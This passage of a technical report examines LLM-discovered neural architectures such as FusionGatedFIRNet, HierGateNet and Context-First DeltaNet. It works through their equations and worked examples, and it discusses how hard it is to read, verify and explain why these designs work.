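The weight c_i is g_l b_i, plus g_s a_i for tokens within the short filter's reach, plus g_v for the current token only. Suppose the short filter averages the last two values, the long one averages the last four, and the gates are 0.8 for the short filter, 0.4 for the long one and 0.1 for the direct copy. The merged filter then has the weights 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, starting from the current token. If the last four values are 5, 3, 2 and 6, latest first, the merged filter and the original gated sum both give 5.3.

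FusionGatedFIRNet is therefore a delta-rule memory that fades at a fixed rate, plus a filter that covers recent values and changes shape from token to token. This reading assumes the program does nothing else to the values between the filters and the gates, and the published description includes no such step.

### Independent gates and a softmax router

Most of the other finalists use a softmax router, which makes the path weights add up to one. The table compares this router with independent gates for three paths.

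| Scores | Softmax router | Independent gates |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, −1 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.27 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 |
| −4, −4, −4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |

When the third score rises from −1 to 2, the router cuts the weight on each of the other two paths from 0.49 to 0.33, although their scores haven't changed. Independent gates leave both weights at 0.88. Unlike a router, a head with independent gates can use the memory and the local filters at full strength for the same token, or nearly shut all of them.

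The first version of the paper presents this as an escape from a "zero-sum" trade-off, which is true of the gates but may not be true of the layer. The standard DeltaNet layer rescales each head's output to a fixed size before the final matrix. If FusionGatedFIRNet does this after adding its paths, only the proportions between the paths matter, so doubling every gate has no effect and the last two rows of the table give practically the same result. Gates of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.27 would then act like shares of 0.43, 0.43 and 0.13, which a router could also produce from other scores.

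Which account is right depends on where one line appears in the program. A reader could check this in a minute with the code, but not from the description alone.

### HierGateNet and the shared template

HierGateNet divides its weight in two steps. It first chooses between a local and a global group of paths, then divides each group's share among its members. It also guarantees every path a minimum, or floor. One simple formula that fits the description is

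w_p = f_p + (1 − F) × G × u_p

where w_p is the weight of path p, f_p is its floor, F is the sum of all the floors, G is the share of the path's group and u_p is the path's share within the group.

Suppose there are four paths, each with a floor of 0.05. The router gives the global group 0.1, and the delta-rule memory gets 0.6 of that. The memory's weight would be 0.06 without floors and 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.06, or about 0.10, with them. If the global group's share fell to 0.001, the memory's weight would be nearly zero without floors but about 0.05 with them. HierGateNet learns a separate floor for each path and head.

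The two steps change how the weights move together, since one decision raises or lowers the weights of a whole group. They don't make new mixtures possible, because a one-step router with suitable scores could produce the same weights for any single token.

All five finalists fit one template, a weighted sum of the outputs of their paths:

o_t = sum over all paths p of w_p y_p

Here y_p is the output of path p, and each design has its own formula for w_p. The table gives the simplest formulas that match the published descriptions. In it, z_p is the score of path p, and each softmax runs over the paths that compete with one another.

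| Finalist | Weight of path p | Other additions |
|---|---|---|
| PathGateFusionNet | C for the direct copy, (1 − C) × softmax(z_p) for the others | A small residual path that is always on, and a gate on each head's output |
| ContentSharpRouter | softmax(z_p / τ), with a learned τ for each head | Scores that also depend on statistics of the paths |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | σ(z_p) | Retention ρ for each head |
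| HierGateNet | f_p + (1 − F) × G × u_p | Floors that depend on the context |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | softmax(z_p), kept above a small minimum, with z_p combining scores for the layer, the head and the token | A training penalty for relying on one path |

C is the share that PathGateFusionNet gives to copying. In ContentSharpRouter, a lower τ makes the router put more weight on the highest score. For example, scores of 2 and 1 become weights of 0.73 and 0.27 when τ is 1, and 0.98 and 0.02 when τ is 0.25.

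Writing the designs this way also shows parts that a description of the trained network can leave out. AdaMultiPathGateNet's penalty affects only training. ContentSharpRouter's τ may be redundant in the same way as the tripled term in one of EvoPrompting's functions. If each head has its own final set of weights for computing scores, dividing the scores by τ is the same as dividing those weights by τ, which training could have done anyway. Such parts can still affect how well a network learns.

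### Plain operations under elaborate names

The first version of the paper contains direct evidence that people can say what some of these designs compute. It puts the system's description of StreamAwareRouter and of HybridGateFlow beside the researchers' restatement, which explains each design in a few plain sentences as a weighted sum of paths.

However, the researchers chose these two examples themselves, and a person can paraphrase a description without checking it against the program. A stronger test would be to give specialists outside the project the code without any description.

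The restatements are useful because the original wording makes simple operations hard to recognise. The paper's accounts of the finalists use some of the same vocabulary:

| Wording | Operation |
|---|---|
| "controllable memory horizon" | Multiply the memory by a learned number below one |
| "allocates budget" | Compute weights that add up to one |
| "prevent gate collapse" | Keep every weight above zero |
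| "fine-grained local control" | Multiply each head's output by a gate |

Some names are misleading. AdaMultiPathGateNet's router is called BalancedSparseGate, but only "balanced" is accurate. A sparse gate normally sets most of its weights to zero, while this one has a minimum that keeps every weight above zero and a penalty that favours even mixtures. At least six of the successful designs have "Transformer" in their names, although the search rules prohibited the ordinary attention that defines a transformer. FusionGate-X and FusionGateX are different designs with different results.

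The prompts probably contributed to this. They require each name to reflect the design's "core innovations". When a proposal repeats an earlier idea, the replacement prompt includes an instruction to avoid that idea's terminology. This may lead the language model to a different idea, or just to a new name for the old one.

### What makes the code easier or harder to read

The Researcher must write each design as a complete layer in PyTorch, a standard framework for neural networks. The layer keeps its parent's inputs and outputs, and its settings are in the same file with default values, so a reader who knows PyTorch can study it without reading the rest of the model. Genesys's unit trees go further and divide the design into named parts.

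The ASI-Arch prompts also require a command that labels each dimension, for example as text position or head, when a program rearranges large blocks of numbers. These programs do this constantly, and the usual commands identify dimensions only by position or size. Xu and colleagues introduced the rule to prevent errors when the number of texts processed at once changes, but the labels also show a reader what each dimension stands for.

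The record of each candidate's parent also helps readers understand the design. If a candidate differs from its parent only in having independent gates instead of a router, someone who knows the parent only needs to understand that change. But the Researcher saves a whole new file each time, so a small idea can come with many incidental changes. *ASI-Evolve*, the later account of the system by Xu and colleagues, describes an optional mode in which the language model proposes only local edits to the parent's program, which would make the intended change much easier to find.

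Old parts can pile up as one design builds on another. ASI-Arch's prompts require new features to be on by default and encourage the Researcher to remove outdated ones, but its checks before training don't look for parts that have no effect. Genesys's checker catches some of these. ASI-Arch's layers must also accept any extra named setting. Python programs written this way usually ignore a misspelled or obsolete setting without reporting an error, so a reader may see an option that does nothing.

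Efficient code also looks different from the equation it implements. The equation for the delta rule updates the memory one token at a time, while the program has to process text in chunks, and a reader can easily miss a mistake or a shortcut in the conversion. Suppose a head's retention is 0.9 and a chunk has 32 tokens. If the program applies the retention at every token, about 3% of an old entry remains after one chunk. If it applies the retention once per chunk, 90% remains. Both programs fit the phrase "learnable, per-head retention parameter", even though the first loses old entries much faster.

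A good comment can prevent this kind of confusion. The DeltaNet file in Frankenstein Transformer opens with the update equation, explains its symbols and names the paper it comes from, so a reader has something to compare the code with. ASI-Arch's prompts request readable code with appropriate comments but don't require an equation. The checker's instructions exclude comments and variable names from review, so a comment may still describe code that a repair has replaced.

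### Does the stated motivation match the program?

Each ASI-Arch design comes with a motivation, a short statement of what the Researcher changed and why. The Researcher has to write the code before the motivation. Xu and colleagues argue that having one agent write both in a single pass avoids the mismatch that occurs when one agent writes a plan and another turns it into code. This is a sensible precaution, as Genesys had that problem with one of its possible coders.

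But two other agents may edit the program afterwards, the checker before training and the debugger if training fails. Neither is instructed to revise the motivation when the code changes.

In one hypothetical case, a design's motivation describes a separate retention for each head. Training crashes because two blocks of numbers have incompatible shapes, and the debugger fixes the crash by using one retention for all heads. The repaired model trains normally and scores well, but its record still describes a separate retention for each head, so the next Researcher may try to improve a feature that no longer exists.

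The system checks for such gaps only after training. The Analyzer reads the code and the motivation, and its prompt includes an instruction to identify any differences. Its findings go into the experiment report. The fitness formula has no separate penalty for a mismatch, so a design with a wrong description can still become a parent. The first version of the paper doesn't report how many mismatches the Analyzer found.

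Mismatches occur in related systems, as with EvoPrompting's MaxMean and probably Genesys's VQH. We can't tell from these two cases how common mismatches are among ASI-Arch's designs, which go through different checks.

Outsiders could check what the designs compute, because Liu and colleagues list all 106 designs from the original count in their public code release. Many checks would not require training a model. For example, to test the claim that FusionGatedFIRNet's gates are independent, someone could raise the score of one path and measure whether the other paths contribute less to the layer's final output. The same test would show whether a later rescaling step makes the paths compete again.

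### Too many designs to read

Suppose a specialist needs two hours to read one program closely and write it out as equations. The 105 successful designs would take 210 hours, or more than five working weeks. All 1,773 candidates would take about 3,500 hours, or roughly two working years. Reading the designs as variations on their shared template would be much quicker. If someone who knows the template needs only 20 minutes to find what a design adds, the 105 would take 35 hours and the full set about 590.

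ASI-Arch's developers left most of this reading to language models. To find out which components the system preferred, Xu and colleagues had a language model read every motivation and list the parts that the design changed. This produced about 5,000 mentions, fewer than three per design, which people then sorted into 40 categories. The finding that the system favours gates and convolutions is therefore based on what the motivations describe, and nobody counted the parts in the programs themselves. Xu and colleagues used the same mentions to trace where the components came from, and the check for repeated ideas also compares motivations, so a wrong motivation can distort several results.

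The Analyzer's reports are a second kind of summary. A single experiment produces long logs and many scores, too much to pass on in full. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu and colleagues explain that the Analyzer receives all the logs and scores and condenses them into a short report, which later rounds use instead.

The condensing can make a weak result look firm. The Analyzer is prompted to describe results in words, such as "commonsense reasoning improved significantly", instead of giving scores. Its prompt also contains reference results for the small baseline models. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell whom or what a pronoun refers to, DeltaNet scored 50.4% and Gated DeltaNet 45.6%. Each question has two possible answers, so neither model did much better than guessing. A report written as instructed might state that Gated DeltaNet is worse at resolving pronouns, without the scores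 that would give a later agent reason to doubt it.

People could check the summaries by reading the programs for thirty designs picked at random from the 105, which would take about 60 hours at the slower pace. If all thirty programs matched their motivations, the share of mismatches among the 105 would probably be below 10%. If several did not, anyone using the component counts would know to consult the code.

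## Can anyone explain why the discovered designs work?

The published explanations of why the ASI-Arch finalists work are hypotheses that, as far as is known, nobody has tested properly. Context-First DeltaNet is partly explained, because its equations follow from an established principle and one experiment provides evidence about one of its design choices.

### What an explanation has to survive

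Suppose someone claims that FusionGatedFIRNet beats DeltaNet because its long filter handles nearby wording and leaves the memory free for distant facts. If researchers retrain the design without the long filter and it does just as well, the claim is wrong.

If the design does worse without the filter, the claim could still be wrong, because removing the filter also leaves the network with fewer weights and less computation. A fair test would use the saved weights and computation elsewhere, perhaps in wider layers. If the design then does as well as the original, the filter helped because it added capacity.

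Even if a filter helps at equal size and compute, the reason might be something else, such as steadier training. If the claim about nearby wording is right, the filter should help most on words that depend on their neighbours, and the memory should recall distant facts better when the filter is there. We would expect neither result if the filter only made training steadier. Yang and colleagues ran this kind of test on Gated DeltaNet when they compared filler and essays.

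Removal tests can also miss parts that matter. FusionGatedFIRNet has a short filter and a long one that cover some of the same tokens. Removing only one might barely change performance because the other still covers those tokens, but removing both might lower it substantially.

### Motivations are predictions, and easy ones

The ASI-Arch Researcher writes its motivation for each design before training, so the motivation is a prediction, though usually an easy one. Since 76% of the candidates beat DeltaNet, predicting only an improvement over DeltaNet would be right about three times out of four, regardless of the reason given. Under the prompt that Xu and colleagues print, the Researcher must give "solid theoretical justification" for every change, but it doesn't have to say what result would count against that justification.

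The agents behind Context-First DeltaNet faced a harder test, because many of their proposals built on recent strong candidates. Of 41 candidates that could be compared with an earlier candidate they built on, 32 failed to beat it. Some of those 32 proposals may have been right about a narrower effect that didn't improve the overall score. But each came with a stated reason to expect a benefit and had passed two reviews, so a plausible argument was a poor predictor of whether a candidate would beat the earlier one.

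### What the Analyzer can infer from relatives

After training, ASI-Arch's Analyzer compares the design with its parent and siblings (other designs made from the same parent). Xu and colleagues call this "approximating an ablation study" and argue that it helps the system understand why designs succeed. The comparison requires no extra training runs, and the prompt sensibly includes an instruction to check whether similar changes had similar effects elsewhere.

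The Researcher's prompt calls for "significant architectural modifications, not just tweaks", which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each change. The motivations mention almost three changed components per design on average. Three changes can be present or absent in eight combinations, and comparing a parent with its child covers only two of them, the one with no changes and the one with all three. Siblings may happen to cover a few more.

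Chance differences in benchmark scores are another problem. The small models score well above zero on eight of the 12 accuracy benchmarks in the Analyzer's reference table. If two designs were equally good, at least one of those eight benchmarks would show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level in about a third of comparisons (1 − 0.95^8 = 0.34). The Analyzer has to give mechanisms for both improvements and declines, so it will sometimes explain a difference that would disappear in another training run.

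By contrast, the single agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) designed an image network by changing one thing at a time, in about 100 experiments over ten weeks. The agent recorded its motivation before each run, and the workflow kept the change only if the result improved. One early change accounted for roughly 80% of the total accuracy gain on CIFAR-10.

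This method identifies the important change much more clearly than ASI-Arch's records do. But it shows each change's effect only in the network at that moment, and it would discard two changes that help only in combination. Safdar and Saadeldin also found that decisions made at small scale could work badly on larger problems. They present their findings as observations from one run, not as general laws.

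### The missing two-by-two experiment

Researchers would learn more about FusionGatedFIRNet from a small experiment than from the existing comparisons. They would train four versions, with and without the long filter, and with either gates that change for every token or path weights that stay fixed after training. They would keep the rest of the layer the same, except for widening the smaller versions until all four had the same number of parameters. Each version would get the same amount of training computation.

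The perplexities below are invented, though the gap between the top and bottom rows is close to the real one between DeltaNet and FusionGatedFIRNet.

| Version | If each part helps separately | If the parts need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Gates only | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Long filter only | 16.0 | 16.9 |
| Both | 15.8 | 15.8 |

The top and bottom rows are the same in both cases, so comparing only the original and the finished design can't distinguish them. The middle rows can. Statisticians measure the difference as an interaction:

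interaction = (both − filter only) − (gates only − neither)

It is 0 in the first case, where the filter provides most of the benefit and a designer could remove the gates and lose little of it. It is −1.0 in the second case, where the discovery is the combination of the filter and the gates.

The interaction is calculated from four results, which makes its random error twice that of a single run, so each version would need several runs with different seeds. ASI-Arch's tests at 340 million weights took between 25 and 67 processor-hours per design, depending on which count of designs is right. Three runs of each version, or 12 in total, would therefore take between 300 and 800 processor-hours, at most 4% of what the search used. Xu and colleagues report no such experiment for any finalist.

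### Do the rules work in other families?

Xu and colleagues tested whether the features shared by the 105 successful designs would improve other architectures. The system summarised those features as rules about routing, gating and stability, then used the rules to rewrite Mamba2, HGRN2 and GLA. Only GLA gained more than half a point of accuracy.

The improvement in GLA is probably real, because its perplexity, a steadier measure, also improved. It fell by 11% on Wikipedia text and by 32% on LAMBADA. HGRN2's perplexity fell by 2% on Wikipedia text but rose by 6% on LAMBADA, and Mamba2's fell by 4% on LAMBADA.

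The accuracy gains for Mamba2 and HGRN2 could easily be luck. The system generated variants for each family, and the paper reports one selected from them. If each score has a random error of half a point and five variants are no better than the original, the highest-scoring variant would still appear to beat the original by about 0.6 points.

GLA was also the weakest of the three at the start. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rules suit GLA because it resembles DeltaNet, and that the other two had less room to improve. If resemblance matters, the rules should help a strong relative of DeltaNet, such as Gated DeltaNet, whereas if room to improve matters, they should help a weak design that is unlike DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues don't report results for either test.

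The transfer results suggest that something in the rules can repair a weakness that GLA shares with DeltaNet, but they don't show which rule is responsible. The results table doesn't list the variants' sizes or speeds, so extra capacity could also explain the improvement.

### The update rule of Context-First DeltaNet

Context-First DeltaNet is a better candidate for an explanation because it makes one compact change to a known design. Each head keeps a matrix S, as Gated DeltaNet-2 does, and also a vector m, which contributes equally to every read. Both are empty at the start of a text. For each token, the matrix first fades a little, which gives S̄. In the notation of the earlier sections, the head then makes four calculations, which Liu and colleagues set out in an appendix:

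δ_t = ṽ_t − (S̄_t e_t + c β_t m_(t-1))

m_t = m_(t-1) + (c / κ_t) δ_t

r_t = ṽ_t − (S̄_t e_t + c β_t m_t)

S_t = S̄_t + (1 / κ_t) r_t a_t^T

Here ṽ is the new value after its write gate. The first line computes δ, the error when the matrix and the vector together predict ṽ. The second line corrects the vector. The third computes the remaining error, r, and the fourth stores r in the matrix.

The other symbols control where and how strongly the head writes. The address a is the key measured from a learned reference point μ and multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The erase gates scale each component of a to give the address e, and β is the average erase gate. The learned number ρ sets the vector's influence through c = √ρ, and κ corrects for changes in the length of the address.

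At the design's starting values, μ is 0, κ is 1 and ρ is 1/128, so c is about 0.088. Suppose the value is 20 and all the gates are 0.5, so ṽ is 10. Both memories are empty, so the error is 10.

1. The vector moves by 0.088 × 10, to 0.88.
2. The remaining error is 10 − 0.088 × 0.5 × 0.88, or 9.96.
3. The matrix stores 9.96 under the address.

If the head now reads with the same key, the matrix contributes 9.88 and the vector 0.08, before a final rescaling. If it reads with a perpendicular key, it gets only the vector's 0.08.

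A single token therefore hardly changes the vector, but repeated values add up. If 100 consecutive tokens carry the same value under mutually perpendicular keys, the vector's contribution to every read grows to about 6.5. The vector gradually collects what the values have in common, as an intercept should, and the matrix stores what is specific to each key.

Setting ρ and μ to zero turns the design back into Gated DeltaNet-2, so the published comparison between the two tests the effect of removing the whole addition. The comparison is fair because the addition adds only about 8,000 learned parameters to a small model with 155 million, and Liu and colleagues matched the training computation. No ASI-Arch finalist has passed a test this well controlled. However, the evidence comes from one training run per design at each size, all with the same seed.

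### Four agents and one reversal

The four agents in turn contributed the vector m, the reference point μ, the correction κ and the order of the two updates, all of which are easy to find in these equations. Each head can have its own reference point, where the matrix contributes nothing and the vector alone determines the output.

The design needs κ because the reference point moves. If a and c are joined into one longer address, κ equals the squared length of that address. Suppose μ has length 0.1 and points in the same direction as the key, and ρ is at its starting value. Then κ is 0.81, and with the erase gates fully open, a correction without κ would fall 19% short. The third agent could justify κ mathematically before anyone trained a model.

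The order of the two corrections was harder to work out by reasoning alone. The agents initially put the matrix first and reversed the order only after seeing the test results. Liu and colleagues say the new order helps because it gives shared information priority over information that belongs to particular keys.

The reversal is direct evidence that the order matters, because it changed one choice and left the parts in place. The explanation is less certain, because in the example, putting the vector first still leaves the matrix with 99.6% of the error. Even at the most extreme values the formulas allow, the vector could take only about 16% of the error away from the matrix.

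The order has a much larger effect on the vector. If the matrix-first version used the same formulas in the opposite order, the matrix in the example would first store the full 10. It would then predict 4.96 for the current address, leaving an error of 5.04, and the vector would move by 0.45 instead of 0.88. Vector-first order may therefore help because the vector learns about twice as fast. Researchers could test this by keeping the matrix first and doubling the vector's step. If the results matched those of Context-First DeltaNet, faster learning would be the better explanation.

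The scores behind the reversal are also noisy. During the search, each model answered 256 questions from each of eight reasoning benchmarks, so the average has a random error of about one point. The retrieval score used the shortcut that later misranked models on the filler task. Perplexity, the most dependable of the three measures, was better with the order the agents rejected.

Liu and colleagues did not remove m, μ or κ separately from the final design, so readers can't tell how much each contributes. The published description gives the starting value of ρ but not its value after training, which would show how much the trained network uses the vector. The idea of shared information also doesn't explain why the design's strengths and weaknesses in the retrieval tests with essays and filler changed between the two model sizes.

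In a more demanding test, researchers could join two unrelated documents and measure each design's loss on the first few hundred tokens after the join. The vector never fades by itself, so if it stores the general context of a text, it should hold outdated information just after the join. Context-First DeltaNet should therefore lose some of its advantage there and regain it later.

### Systems that keep score of their hypotheses

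Liu and colleagues require each proposal to name a result that would count against it, but they don't report how often that result occurred. HypoExplore, the system in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*, comes closer to keeping such a record. It stores every hypothesis with a confidence between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. After each experiment, language-model agents judge whether the evidence supports or contradicts the hypothesis and how strong it is, and the system adjusts the confidence c:

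supporting evidence: c becomes c + 0.2 w (1 − c)

contradicting evidence: c becomes c − 0.2 w c

The strength w is at most 1. Three results in a row that strongly support a hypothesis raise its confidence from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.68, then 0.74. The paper calls a hypothesis confirmed when its confidence is above 0.7. By the end of the search, 19 of the 117 hypotheses had been confirmed, three had been refuted, and 95 remained uncertain.

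The hypothesis behind the best network is uncertain by this standard. The hypothesis is that three or four "global tokens", small vectors that gather information from the whole image and send it back, stop the network from relying too much on texture. Its confidence was 0.601, with three results for it and two against, yet the paper discusses it among the confirmed hypotheses. Another hypothesis is listed with a confidence of 0.830 after three supporting results, although the paper's formula and settings allow at most 0.744.

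HypoExplore's hypotheses did have some predictive value. Each one predicts whether a change will raise or lower accuracy relative to the parent network:

| Confidence before the experiment | Predictions | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 24 | 58% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 109 | 65% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 30 | 80% |

The paper compares these figures with a chance rate of 50%, which is too low a baseline. In a separate count of 264 applications of hypotheses, about 62% led to an improvement, so someone who always predicted improvement would be right about that often. Overall, the predictions in the table were right 67% of the time. The top group's 80% is more impressive, because if the true rate were 62%, a result that good would occur by chance about one time in 30.

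Correctly predicting the direction of an effect doesn't confirm the stated reason for it. HypoExplore's coding agent also adjusts training settings for each network, so a child may beat its parent because of better settings. A more specific test of the texture hypothesis could use pictures that combine the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. If global tokens reduce reliance on texture, networks that have them should classify these pictures as cats more often than equally large networks without them.

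### Human designers often don't know either

Human researchers also adopt designs they can't explain. In 2020 Noam Shazeer tested gated feed-forward layers in transformers. An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies its input by learned weights and applies a simple function φ. A gated layer multiplies that result, component by component, by a second learned transformation of the same input:

ordinary: φ(W x)

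gated: (P x) ⊙ φ(W x)

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) found that Transformers worked better with gated feed-forward layers than with ungated ones. The paper concludes, "We offer no explanation as to why these architectures seem to work", and attributes their success to "divine benevolence". Most modern open language models use gated layers.

He had no explanation, but he had good evidence that the gate was responsible, and others soon added more. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compares the designs in a different codebase, each with 223 million weights and the same number of operations. With a standard function called GeLU, adding the gate lowered the final loss from 1.863 to 1.807. The same study includes the Evolved Transformer, which was found by an automatic search before language models were used to discover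 designs. It had slightly fewer weights and needed fewer operations, but it trained more slowly and ended with a loss of 1.890, worse than the plain transformer's 1.865.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) partly explained the gated layers in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, six years after Shazeer's paper. They studied how quickly training removes different kinds of error. The condition number is the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates. The standard bound guarantees a thousandfold reduction in error after about 690 steps when the condition number is 100, and after about 66 steps when it is 10.

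Lyu and colleagues prove that gating lowers this ratio in simplified two-layer networks with random inputs. Their account implies that gated networks should fit their training data faster. In their experiments, which included GPT-2, an older language model, gating had little effect on the gap between performance on training data and on new data, which suggests that faster training is the main benefit. The proof doesn't cover full-sized language models, so the explanation is still incomplete.

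People use gated layers without a complete theory of why they work, so it would be unfair to demand one for the finalists. A fair standard is the evidence for gated layers from 2020 and 2021, which the finalists don't have. Experiments in those years isolated the gate's effect at equal model size and compute, and other researchers reproduced the result.

Some human designs begin with a reason, too. *FG²-GDN* (2026), which presents a later relative of Gated DeltaNet, describes the delta rule as a step of gradient descent, the standard method for reducing an error gradually. The error is the squared difference between what the memory returns for a key and the value it should return:

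L(S) = ½ ‖S k − v‖²

The delta rule changes S by a multiple of (v − S k) k^T, which is the direction that reduces the squared error between S k and v fastest. Plain linear attention corresponds to a different objective, which rewards an ever larger match between S k and v and has no optimum. Its memory can therefore grow without limit, while the delta rule stops changing S once the value is right. Much of this reasoning also applies to Context-First DeltaNet, which solves the same kind of problem with an intercept added. But the objective doesn't determine how a router should divide weight between a memory and two filters, so it can't explain the most distinctive part of the finalists.

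### What trained finalists could reveal

Everything so far concerns architectures, but researchers could also train a finalist and study how the network uses its parts. This would produce better hypotheses about why the design helps.

The router weights are the easiest thing to measure. If the router gives more weight to the short filter inside common phrases and to the memory when a name reappears, the paths have probably specialised. But a path's contribution also depends on the size of its output. A path with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 20 adds a signal of length 2, more than twice what a path with a weight of 0.9 and an output of length 1 adds. Some weights also reflect the design's own rules. AdaMultiPathGateNet's training penalty pushes the weights towards an even mixture, so an even mixture there wouldn't show that the network needs every path.

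A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's internal state. For example, it might recover from the memory matrix which city a text mentioned 500 tokens earlier. If the probe succeeded, that would show that the matrix contains the information, though the network might never use it.

Researchers could test whether a finalist uses its memory matrix by intervening on it. They could run the model on two texts that are identical except that one mentions Paris and the other Rome, then copy the memory matrix from the Rome run into the Paris run. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the memory matrix carried the fact. If it doesn't, the fact probably reached the answer by another path.

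Testing whether a design needs a part requires retraining the network without it, not just disabling the part in a trained network. Closing the long filter in a trained network might ruin its performance because the other parts learned to depend on the filter, but a network trained without the filter might do just as well.

The most familiar tool, the attention map, doesn't apply directly to plain linear attention. It shows a transformer's softmax weights, and Cerruti and colleagues point out that plain linear attention lacks their normalisation and sharp focus.

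The delta rule adds another difficulty, because later tokens change what earlier ones stored. The step-by-step DeltaNet layer in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) multiplies the old memory by (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) at every token, where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Applying this repeatedly gives the effective weight of token i in the output at token t:

A_(t,i) = β_i k_i^T (I − β_(i+1) k_(i+1) k_(i+1)^T) … (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) q_t

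In the earlier example of interference, the memory stored 2 under the key (1, 0) and then 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8), with β at 1. For the query (1, 0), the effective weights on these two values are 0.64 and 0.60, which give the output of 4.28. For the query (0, 1), they are −0.48 and 0.80. Such weights can be mapped, but a reader can't interpret them as shares of attention, because they can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. Each key also passes through a short filter first, so it mixes information from several neighbouring tokens.

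*DeltaTrace* (2026) describes a method that gives each input token a positive or negative score for its contribution to the output of a network with Gated DeltaNet layers. The method works backwards from the output through the gates and memory updates. The finalists contain similar memories, but researchers would have to extend the method to cover the finalists' routers and parallel filters.

Xu and colleagues don't report router measurements, probes or interventions for the trained finalists, and it is unclear whether anyone else has done this work. The public code makes such a study possible, but the smallest models would have almost no recall to study. At 20 million weights, DeltaNet predicted the last word correctly on only 0.2% of LAMBADA passages and extracted no facts from the FDA documents. Models with 340 million weights, which reach about 30% on LAMBADA in the transfer experiments,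 would be a more realistic starting point.
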